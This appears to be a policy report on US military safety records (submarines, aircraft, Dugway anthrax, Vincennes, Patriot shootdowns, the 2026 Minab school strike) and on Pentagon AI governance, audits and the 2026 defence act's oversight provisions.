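This problem affects comparisons within a single campaign less, because the same records show both failures and successes. Peurifoy warned Graves in 1974 and Glenn in 1989 about the older weapons, and only Glenn took the warning further. The comparison is imperfect, because by 1989 Peurifoy could also show a picture of the Grand Forks fire and cite Moe's review. The Air Force accepted the new safety system in new bombs but resisted changing old ones. The Drell panel asked for safer electrical systems and a redesigned Trident warhead, and got only the electrical systems, which took little away from range or explosive power. In each of the last two pairs, the dangers were similar and the armed forces chose the change that required less of them.

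## The safety record of submarines, aircraft, laboratories and automated weapons

Armed forces keep nuclear weapons in storage or on alert most of the time, but they operate submarines, aircraft and missile batteries every day. These systems have had enough accidents to show which risks defence organisations manage well and which they neglect.

### Submarines and their reactors

The US Navy had some warning that Thresher's pipes might fail. According to the *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) to Congress, the submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new method, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship. About 14 per cent were substandard, which suggests that the whole submarine had more than 400 such joints. Thresher sailed anyway, and investigators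 thought that a burst joint had probably started the flooding.

According to NAVSEA, the Navy immediately limited how deep its submarines could dive. It then set up a safety programme, SUBSAFE. *Submarine Safety in the U.S. Navy* (Eccles, 2013) describes the programme's purpose as "maximum reasonable assurance" that the hull will not flood and that the crew can recover if it does. SUBSAFE does not cover collisions, fires or injuries at work, so its inspectors can concentrate on the parts that keep water out and bring the submarine back to the surface.

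Three offices share authority over each submarine. The programme manager controls the budget and schedule, but may choose only among designs that the Navy's engineers have accepted. The engineers' office, which Sullivan ran, sets the technical requirements and decides whether to allow exceptions. A separate quality office audits the shipyards. A manager who is running late cannot waive a requirement, because only the engineers' office can do that, and it is not responsible for the schedule.

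Shipyards must also keep a signed record of each critical measurement and test as proof of their work. If a record is missing, the Navy treats the work as undone. A submarine without a certificate may operate only under restrictions.

The Navy made an exception to the SUBSAFE rules for the submarine Scorpion, which was lost in 1968. It had postponed Scorpion's safety work to keep the submarine available, and let it operate only at limited depth. Nobody has established why Scorpion sank, and Navy officials have said that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss.

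The system can also miss fraud. Between 1985 and 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength tests on more than 240 batches of steel, much of it for submarine hulls. A colleague at the foundry noticed altered test cards after the Navy's audits had missed the fraud for three decades. No submarine sank as a result, perhaps because the designers had left a generous margin of strength.

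The Navy's reactor programme is older than SUBSAFE and has a different structure. One office designs the reactors, trains the crews, inspects the ships and disposes of the fuel. Its director serves for eight years, far longer than most senior officers stay in a post, and also holds a position in the Department of Energy, so no admiral has sole authority over the job. *Statement of Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman* (2003) described a culture in which everyone is responsible for safety and no separate department has to impose it. SUBSAFE does have a separate audit office, so either structure can work. In both programmes, the people who judge whether a design is safe have real power and do not depend on the officer who wants the ship.

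The Navy reports that its ships have never had a reactor accident. By 2003 their reactors had run for more than 5,000 reactor-years. If accidents happened at a constant rate, that record would be strong evidence against a rate above about one in 1,700 reactor-years. It is much better evidence than eighty years without an accidental nuclear explosion, because the Navy runs many reactors at once.

Knowing how SUBSAFE works is not enough to reproduce it. The NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003) describes how a NASA team closely examined the programme in the second half of 2002 and issued an interim report on 20 December. Six weeks later the space shuttle Columbia broke up, killing its crew of seven. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers had asked for pictures of possible damage to the wing, but managers had not obtained them. Six weeks was too short to reform NASA,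 but the agency had known about SUBSAFE's methods for much longer. According to Orzalli, who chaired the SUBSAFE oversight committee from 2010 to 2012, investigators of both the Challenger and Columbia losses used the programme as a standard.

### Aircraft

Military aircraft crash far more often than submarines sink. In 1954 the US Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft in accidents. Over the following decades, the two services cut their rate of serious accidents by more than 90 per cent. Angled carrier decks let a pilot who missed the landing take off again instead of hitting parked aircraft, and squadrons adopted standard procedures for each type of aircraft.

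The recent trend is worse. The rate of the most serious accidents, which the Pentagon calls Class A, was about 55 per cent higher per 100,000 flight hours in the 2024 budget year than in 2020, according to figures it gave Congress in 2025. Accidents over that period killed 90 people and destroyed 89 aircraft. An accident is Class A if it kills or permanently disables someone, destroys an aircraft or passes a cost threshold, which was $2.5 million in the early 2020s.

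The military services had plenty of warning about aviation safety. In 2020 a commission that Congress had set up reported that 198 people had died in military aviation accidents between 2013 and 2018. It blamed too little flying time, unpredictable budgets and extra duties that kept pilots and mechanics from their main work. It also recommended creating the Joint Safety Council, which can collect better data but has no power to increase squadrons' flying hours.

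A collision near Washington in January 2025 showed how an organisation can overlook even frequent near misses. An Army helicopter hit an airliner approaching Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. In records from October 2021 to December 2024, federal investigators found 85 occasions near the airport, about two a month, when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft had passed within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The Army flew the helicopters, while the civil aviation authority drew the routes and controlled the traffic. Each could treat its own procedures as sound, although very little space separated the helicopter route from the landing path.

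### Live anthrax from Dugway

Some accidents happen repeatedly without anyone noticing. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland found live anthrax in a sample that was supposed to contain only dead spores. The sample came from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah that grew anthrax spores, killed them with radiation and sent them to laboratories that needed harmless material to test their detectors. Dugway had been sending out live spores for about ten years. Investigators traced suspect samples to nearly 200 laboratories, in all 50 states and several foreign countries. About 30 people took antibiotics as a precaution, and nobody became ill.

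When officials tested Dugway's remaining stock, 17 of 33 supposedly dead batches contained live spores. The laboratory had checked each batch before shipping it, but its test could easily miss live spores. Suppose technicians test 5 per cent of the liquid in a vial that contains ten surviving spores. The chance that all ten are in the untested part is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, so a dangerous vial would usually pass. Radiation can also damage a spore without killing it, and a damaged spore may recover after the test.

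The Pentagon's review found that scientists had no agreed standard for killing anthrax spores, and that its own laboratories used different procedures. An Army investigation criticised complacent leaders at Dugway but found no single person directly responsible for the shipments. Afterwards the Pentagon gave the Army responsibility for biological safety across all Pentagon laboratories. Dugway's staff handled live anthrax in protective laboratories, but they put other organisations' staff at risk by shipping material they wrongly believed to be harmless. Almost no customer tested the material and complained.

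### How the Pentagon rates a hazard

The Pentagon's main tool for managing such risks is MIL-STD-882E, the 2012 system safety standard. Slides published by NDIA, an association of defence companies, show how it combines a hazard's severity and probability into one rating:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
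| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The result determines who may accept the risk. Only the service's most senior acquisition official can accept a High risk, while an executive who oversees a group of related programmes can accept a Serious one. The programme manager can accept a Medium or Low risk alone. For High and Serious risks, a representative of the troops who will use the equipment must also agree, according to the text quoted by AcqNotes, a reference site on defence purchasing.

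For example, suppose a new air-defence battery could mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile and shoot it down. Someone would die, so the hazard is Catastrophic. Engineers estimate the chance at one in 2,000 over the battery's life. The standard's suggested range for Remote runs from one in a million to one in a thousand, so the risk is Serious. A software change then cuts the chance 250-fold, to one in 500,000, but the rating is still Remote and Serious, so the manager gets no credit for the improvement. If another change cut the chance to one in two million, the hazard would become Improbable and the risk Medium, and the manager could accept it alone.

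The result also depends on whether the engineers assess a single battery or the whole fleet. If the Army buys 100 of the original batteries and each has an independent one-in-2,000 chance of such an accident, the chance of at least one accident is about 5 per cent. Under the same numerical ranges, the hazard for the whole fleet is Probable and the risk is High. Carl Walske removed a similar ambiguity from the nuclear standard in 1968, but here the programme has to decide which measure to use.

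Software fits the matrix badly because it does not wear out. A faulty program fails every time it meets the conditions that trigger the fault, so its failure rate depends on how often those conditions arise in war, which nobody knows in advance. The standard therefore rates software by how much control it has over the hazard, and requires more analysis and testing as that control increases. The requirements are strictest for software that can cause a catastrophe by itself and much lighter for software that only informs a person's decision. If a developer leaves out the required work on the latter, the standard generally rates the remaining risk as Medium even when the possible harm is catastrophic, so a programme manager could accept the risk alone.

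A decision-support system, which recommends targets for a person to accept or reject, would probably fall into the standard's less demanding category. This makes sense if people check the software's recommendations, but experiments on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine more than its accuracy warrants, give reason to doubt that they will. The standard may not apply to the most important fault, an old address in an intelligence database, because engineers who apply it look for hazards in equipment.

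Interactions between separately approved systems also create risks. A missile battery's engineers may count an aircraft's identification signal as a safeguard, while the aircraft's engineers assume that the battery's crew will check before firing. Both teams can then honestly record a low risk. The standard's optional analysis of interacting systems could expose these conflicting assumptions, but only if a contract required it.

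### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. About seven minutes later the crew fired two missiles at what they believed was an attacking F-14 fighter.

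Recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system showed that the system had correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed and sent a civilian identification code. Several crew members nevertheless reported that the airliner was descending towards them. One operator also picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because he had not moved his equipment's search area along with the airliner. Investigators concluded that stress had led the men to see what they expected. The captain of a nearby American frigate saw the same aircraft and decided that it was not a threat.

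The equipment still made these mistakes easier. The large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings during the battle. The network had also given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a distant aircraft, so anyone who asked about the old number could have received the distant aircraft's altitude.

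The Navy's response to an earlier disaster also contributed. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the Navy blamed the captain for failing to defend his ship. Commanders in the Gulf learned that waiting to fire could kill their crews and end their careers. They had no comparable lesson about firing too soon. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, notes that investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. That verdict is accurate but leaves out the displays and the incentives, which the Navy could have changed before the battle.

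### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In March, one battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew. On 2 April, another shot down an American F/A-18, killing the pilot. Between these two incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft, but nobody was hurt.

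Machine error played a larger part here than on the Vincennes. The Patriot's software classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, because its criteria for such missiles were too broad. The Tornado's identification equipment also appears to have failed. The F/A-18 appeared on Patriot screens as a ballistic missile.

The crews had very little time and had learned to trust the computer. The crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide. In the F/A-18 case, according to Paul Scharre, an officer told a battery to ready its launchers but did not order it to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

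The Army had made such errors likely. Some batteries lacked proper communications, so their crews could not compare their radar data with data from other radars. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the Patriot for decades, found that tests had revealed the classification problem before the war but nobody had solved it. Crews had also trained mainly to stop missiles, not to tell them apart from friendly aircraft, although there were thousands of times more aircraft than missiles over Iraq.

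Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. If every flight had passed within range, and the software had recognised all nine missiles and mistaken only one flight in a thousand for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms and nine true ones. A crew that trusted every alarm would have been wrong 82 per cent of the time. In reality many flights stayed out of range, and crews rejected some false alarms. But the calculation shows why a test against a few targets can make automation look much safer than it will be in a crowded sky.

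### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, an attack hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Egypt Independent reports that Iranian state media put it at 168 children and 14 adults, while EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths.

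At least one American missile struck the school, according to a reconstruction by the Associated Press (2026). The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff plan strikes. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* describes Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as an extra "reasoning layer" inside Maven.

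The official explanation remains secret. In April, investigators gave their findings to Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release them (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but it had still not done so by 26 November. Everything publicly known about the causes therefore comes from officials speaking to journalists, usually anonymously.

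Those officials say the failure began years earlier. An intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the *Los Angeles Times*. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years late. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese account of the American reports, adds that satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch.

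The most important disagreement is about what the software did. The Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* reported in March that officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* said the same, citing its own sources. By September, 凤凰网 was relaying reports that investigators had found that excessive reliance on AI was one of the causes. Some Central Command staff had apparently expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

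However, sources told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for preparing targets did contain warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Both accounts could be true if the software warned about the age of the data but could not tell that this building had become a school. If so, staff may have seen the general warning too often to heed it, while counting on a specific warning that the software could not give.

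A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying faults in the intelligence (凤凰网). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). In October Palantir's technology chief said the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no effect on operations (Stan, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, 2026), but replacing the model would not correct an old entry in the target database.

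Machine error in the narrow sense has not been proven so far. The human error was failing to check an old target against recent pictures, although nobody outside the military knows who should have checked or whether they had time. The organisational causes are clearer. The databases were not connected, and the formal step for verifying the intelligence behind a target was optional. The Decoder reports that it is still uncertain whether Central Command took that step. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that there was no excuse for failing to verify intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

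Speed explains Minab less well than it explains the Patriot shootings, although many critics blame it. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, and *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports witnesses' warning to Congress in September that human approval may not give people real control over such systems. But the school was a fixed building, the attack came on the first day of a war that Washington had planned, and the evidence had been available for years. Central Command had time to check before the war began, unless it compiled its target list in a great hurry.

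Automation may have done more harm by increasing the number of strikes. American forces hit 13,000 targets within 38 days. If one entry in a thousand were as out of date as the one for Minab, they would have attacked the wrong place 13 times. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that would help prevent such harm, "so they don't get them". An inexpensive automatic comparison with public maps could have caught this error. Automation can also protect people. According to the Washington Institute, an American commander credited AI with cutting the time to warn aircrews of threats from about half an hour to seconds.

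Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that even if the American military hit the school in Minab by accident, it was at fault for failing to take all the feasible precautions that the laws of war require. The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

### Whose lives, how often and who is responsible

These cases suggest that safety is strong where accidents kill a service's own people and happen often enough to learn from, and where someone responsible for preventing them can stop the work.

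| Hazard | Who is mainly at risk | How often it shows itself | Owner who can stop the work | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine flooding | The crew | Every few years before 1963 | Yes | No certified submarine lost |
| Naval reactor accident | The crew and nearby public | Never so far | Yes | No accident reported |
| Aircraft crash | Aircrew and passengers | Many times a year | Only within each service | Much better than in 1954, worse since 2020 |
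| Live anthrax in shipments | Staff of other laboratories | Often, but nobody noticed | No, until 2015 | About ten years of shipments |
| Air defence hitting friendly or civilian aircraft | Other units, allies and civilians | Rarely | Divided | 293 deaths in 1988 and 2003 |
| Strike on a wrongly identified building | Foreign civilians | Often in war, but investigators may never establish the cause | Divided | At least 156 deaths at Minab |

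The reactor programme is the clearest exception, because it became very safe without having an accident of its own to learn from. Its founder, Admiral Hyman Rickover, insisted on strict standards from the start. Besides protecting his crews, he had a strong motive to protect the programme, since a serious accident could have closed ports to nuclear ships and ended it. A powerful leader can apparently make a programme safe before it has had an accident, at least when outsiders can punish it for the first one.

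The V-22 Osprey is an exception of the opposite kind. Its crashes kill American service members and have happened repeatedly, and one programme office is responsible for the aircraft. Yet a Navy review published in December 2025 found that its overall risk had been growing since it entered service because the office had not fixed known problems promptly. Officials' use of the hazard matrix may contribute, since they accept risks one at a time. If an aircraft has 30 accepted hazards, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a crash, the chance of at least one crash is about 3 per cent, though no official had to approve a risk that high. A programme office that also has to keep the aircraft flying may therefore be a poor substitute for independent engineers like SUBSAFE's.

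The Patriot shootings fit the pattern only if "own people" means members of the same service, rather than the armed forces as a whole. The missile crews belonged to the US Army, while the dead were American and British aviators from other services, and each service tends to learn from its own losses. The Navy lost a pilot to a Patriot in 2003, but in December 2024 the crew of its cruiser Gettysburg made a similar mistake over the Red Sea, shooting down an F/A-18 from their own carrier group. Both aviators survived.

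Much of the pattern also has a simpler explanation, which is that some precautions endanger crews in combat. Keeping water out of a submarine never helps an enemy, but a crew that waits to identify an aircraft may die if the aircraft is hostile. The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries faced that choice, so even a reasonable policy could have led to some of their errors. This explains much less about Minab, where the target could not shoot back or move away, and nothing about Dugway.

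In 2023 the Pentagon opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to help commands prevent mistaken strikes and learn from them. It came closer than any earlier office to being responsible for preventing this kind of accident, but it could not stop an operation, and in 2025 the Pentagon's new leaders moved to close it. A fully staffed centre might still have missed one building in Minab, but its job would have included checking how many other entries in the target database were equally old.

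## What policy and audits show about AI in the US military

The Pentagon wrote rules about accidents with autonomous weapons long before it had many such weapons. Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, covers weapons that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further instructions. It aims partly to reduce the risk of "unintended engagements," such as an attack on a friendly aircraft. Designers must consider human error, faulty software and unexpected events on the battlefield, as well as jamming and hacking by an enemy. At least on paper, the Pentagon therefore takes accidents about as seriously as enemy interference.

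### Autonomous weapons and "Responsible AI"

The directive requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A person does not have to approve every shot, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold's *The NDAA* (2026), a commentary on the annual defence act from the Institute for Law & AI. A commander could study the area, decide to launch the weapon and then let it find its own targets.

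Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before troops use it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research. In cases of urgent military need, any of these officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the requirements.

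The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days, in an unclassified notice that gives the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to require another notice when a waiver lasts longer than expected. Without one, a temporary exception could last for years before anyone in Congress looked at it again.

The directive also does not require senior review for some systems that the Pentagon already had reason to worry about. It generally exempts supervised defences that protect bases and ships from incoming missiles, including many uses of Patriot and Aegis. It does not cover decision-support systems at all, because they are not weapons. Maven, the planning software American forces were using when they hit the school in Minab, therefore did not need the three officials' approval.

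Broader rules cover AI that is not part of a weapon. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI. One of them, "governable", means that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off, which is close to a requirement to prevent loss of control. In May 2021 the Deputy Secretary set out six "Responsible AI" tenets for putting the principles into practice. They cover governance, the trust of the troops who use AI, the process for developing and buying it, the written requirements for each system, cooperation with outsiders, and the workforce. The tenet on trust includes testing and monitoring. Under the tenet on requirements, officials are to write the principles into each system's specification.

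A 2022 plan divided this work into 64 tasks and assigned them to offices across the department. According to GAO, the plan presented Responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption, because people are less hesitant to use systems they trust. The office in charge of the programme was likewise supposed both to build trust through rigorous testing and to remove policies that slowed AI down.

### The case for speed

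Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, changed the emphasis in January 2026 with three memoranda on 9 January and a speech three days later. They set out an "AI-first" agenda to be carried out at wartime speed, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. One memorandum, a new AI strategy, set short deadlines for AI projects and a goal of deploying the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. GAO reports that the strategy also expanded "Responsible AI" to include using models free from suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

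The strategy's most quoted claim is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means how well a system does what its designers or users intend. But the claim follows a passage about adoption rates, which Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes at length, so Hegseth may also have meant agreement among the Pentagon's offices. On either reading, he was telling officials not to wait until everything is in order.

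There is a serious argument for this policy. Nobody knows how to make an AI system perfectly aligned, so an armed force that waited for one would wait indefinitely. Meanwhile its staff, who also make mistakes, would continue to work with old databases and too little sleep. An official who requires AI to be perfect will reject systems that are safer than the people they would assist.

Early use can also reveal faults that no test would find. A force that tries out AI in offices and exercises can make mistakes there that it might otherwise make in its first battle. According to an essay by Annett and Giordano for the National Defense University, Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, has said that the department historically used too little AI. If he is right, the department was more often too cautious with AI than too hasty before 2026.

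The largest consideration is the harm from defeat. Suppose six more months of testing would lower the chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people by one percentage point, saving ten lives on average. Suppose the delay would also raise the chance of a military defeat that kills 100,000 people by 0.05 percentage points. The delay would then cause 50 deaths on average, five times as many as it prevented.

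This calculation also shows why the general rule is weak. If the delay raised the chance of defeat by only a two-hundredth of a percentage point, it would cause five deaths on average, and the tests would be worth doing. Nobody can measure such small changes in the chance of losing a war. The answer must also vary between systems, which Hegseth's sentence does not allow for. A late payroll program, for example, will hardly affect the outcome of a war, and a fault in one is unlikely to kill anyone.

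The argument also assumes that safety always takes time, but some precautions take very little, such as automatically comparing a target list with public maps. If Chinese officials also conclude that moving slowly is the greater danger, both countries may cut back on testing without either gaining a lead, as in the model of Armstrong and his colleagues.

Early use of AI can produce learning only if someone records what goes wrong. In a separate 2026 review, GAO examined 13 AI purchases at the Pentagon and three other agencies. It recommended that all four change their policies to require staff to collect and share lessons from such purchases, according to GovWin IQ's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request*. If staff don't share these lessons, one office can repeat a mistake that another has already made, and the Pentagon would take on the risks of adopting AI quickly while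 missing some of the benefits.

The strategy puts heavy emphasis on adoption rates, but according to GAO, officials must also measure how new AI affects their missions. Some critics therefore overstate their case. For example, an article in Inkstick, a foreign policy magazine, quotes the complaint that the strategy measures success by the rate of adoption and not by reliability or performance. An unreliable system should do badly on the measure of mission effects. However, while a missed deadline shows up within a month, a rare accident may not show up in that measure for years.

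In a debate on the national AI strategy organised by Harvard's Belfer Center, some participants feared that AI deployed at great scale could outpace the institutions that govern it. Others pointed to the advantage America gets from its private companies, which can supply advanced AI quickly. Both points can be true, and the supply has grown. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, for the operational use of their AI tools (Fortune, 2026).

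### Ten projects under audit

The best public evidence of what the military does in practice comes from a review GAO published on 14 October 2026. Congress had asked how the Defense Department was carrying out its Responsible AI guidance. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department and asked each about one AI project. The ten were the army, navy, air force, space force and marines, two intelligence agencies, the cyber and special operations commands, and the agency that deals with weapons of mass destruction. The projects included automatic target recognition and "agentic" AI, which can carry out a series of steps on its own.

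EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main results:

- Six respondents said that their offices had identified operational risks from the system, and four said they had not.
- Four said that none of the requirements for their project matched the Responsible AI tenets.
- Seven said that somebody would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know.

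The results on governance were better. All ten had taken at least one step towards it. Nine had created oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so, which is more than had identified what could go wrong with the system in question. Seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities.

GAO did not choose the ten projects to represent the rest. Officials had counted 378 across the department by February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher. Even a random sample of ten would give very imprecise results. The 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 12 to 74 per cent for four projects out of ten, and from about 7 to 65 per cent for three. It would therefore be wrong to say that 40 per cent of military AI projects have not identified their operational risks.

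Ten projects are still enough to suggest that the rules were not working well. If only one project in twenty had failed to identify its risks, a random sample of ten would include four or more such projects only about once in a thousand tries. This result would be very unlikely unless the auditors had picked unusually bad cases. If the offices had instead offered projects they were proud of, the rest of the department would probably look worse. Either way, an AI project in the Pentagon can evidently make some progress without anyone listing its operational risks.

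It is harder to tell how much harm this does. A project may be at an early stage or so harmless that there is little to list. A respondent who does not know about monitoring may work in a different office from the people who will do it. But uncertainty about monitoring is itself a problem for a system that recognises targets, because monitoring is the main way to discover that a model performs worse in the field than in tests.

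Respondents answered between June and August 2025, months before Hegseth's strategy, so the strategy cannot have caused these gaps. The gaps developed under the earlier policy, which put much more emphasis on safety and had been in place for four years. Critics are therefore wrong to blame the problem entirely on the current leadership, although the new deadlines could make the problem worse.

### Too few people to apply the rules

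The review also explains why the rules had less effect than their number would suggest. The Pentagon has had a working council since May 2021 so that its different parts can solve Responsible AI problems together. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an account of the review by the news site Bot Mutiny. During that time, officials from four parts of the department had problems they thought the council could have helped with. The air force, for example, was building its own oversight system and struggled to find out what others had done.

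Officials blamed the gap on competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort to manage AI risks, so indifference is not the only explanation. The same few people seem to have been responsible for several safety tasks at once. The council later met again, but it still had no charter defining its purpose or how often it should meet, and GAO recommended that it get one.

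The staff shortage that Oliverio reported, with only three of ten Responsible AI posts filled, may last for some time. A 2023 memorandum had authorised the posts, including one for an ethicist, but officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the empty ones during a reorganisation. By April 2026 the Pentagon had finished 35 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan. The marines said that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, where much of the most dangerous work presumably happens. The air force said that it could not see enough of the data and algorithms inside the commercial models it used.

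The Pentagon does act on some audits. GAO criticised its AI strategy in 2022, and the department responded the next year with a new one that covered performance and monitoring. It has been slower to act on GAO's request for a timeline for working out who belongs to its AI workforce. The department partly agreed, said it needed more money, and had provided no further update by September 2025.

These findings fit the capacity version of the claim, in which officials want a precaution but cannot carry it out. But someone also decided how much capacity to provide. Only three of the ten posts were filled, and salaries for the other seven would have cost very little compared with the department's spending on AI. In August 2025 the Pentagon also moved its chief AI officer down a level, so that the officer reports to the under secretary for research instead of the Deputy Secretary.

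The Pentagon agreed with both of the auditors' new recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage. Outsiders will find it hard to follow what happens next. In November 2026 the chief AI office became the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". The new name did not change the regulations. But *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's website now lists only two of its leaders. Spokespeople would not say who was in charge of Maven, and an anonymous source told Vincent that several senior posts were empty.

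### Cuts to the test office

The Pentagon's independent test office has also lost staff. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. The official reason was that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law didn't require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. Hegseth expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

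The smaller office has 173 weapon programmes to oversee, or almost four for each member of staff. With the old staff, it would have been fewer than two. The ratio matters more for AI than for most equipment, because a supplier can change a model's behaviour with an update after testing, and testers who have to move on to the next programme will not be there to repeat the tests.

Officials had some grounds for wanting to reform how the Pentagon tests weapons. Leading companies involve testers early and use digital models to test a design repeatedly as it changes, and in December 2025 GAO found that the department's policies did not fully reflect these methods. The old process could therefore be slow without being especially thorough. Adopting the companies' methods would probably reduce both delays and accidents, but it would require testers with expertise in software and modelling, and the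 cuts made such people scarcer.

The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would go further, cutting the test office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Meanwhile, the Senate Armed Services Committee wanted to make the office also responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts to them. If both proposals took effect, the office would have a larger role in preventing AI accidents but much less money.

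### What Congress ordered in the 2026 act

Congress has shown more interest in the long-term risks of AI than the Pentagon did in its strategy. The defence act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, created two groups inside the Pentagon. The first, the AI Futures Steering Committee, has to prepare the department for systems more advanced than any that exist today, including artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The second, a team led by the chief AI officer, has to develop a standard way to assess the models the Pentagon uses.

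| | AI Futures Steering Committee | Model assessment team |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The chief AI officer |
| Deadline to set it up | 1 April 2026 | 1 June 2026 |
| First major product | Report to Congress, with a public part, by 31 January 2027 | Assessment method by 1 June 2027 |
| Later duty | None specified | Assessments of all major AI systems by 1 January 2028 |
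| Ends | 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

The steering committee is the clearest sign that loss of control is formally on the agenda of the Pentagon's top leaders. Its members include the second-highest-ranking officers of the military services. The committee must propose guardrails that preserve human decision-making as far as practical, and examine whether people could override advanced AI.

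Even so, the committee's instructions focus more on adversaries than on accidents. Two of its six duties are about what adversaries might do with AI. The text of *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws, mentions misuse and "risk mitigation" but does not name accidents, malfunctions or loss of control. A conscientious committee would surely cover these under risk mitigation, but a hurried one could comply with the law by writing mostly about China and only briefly about human oversight.

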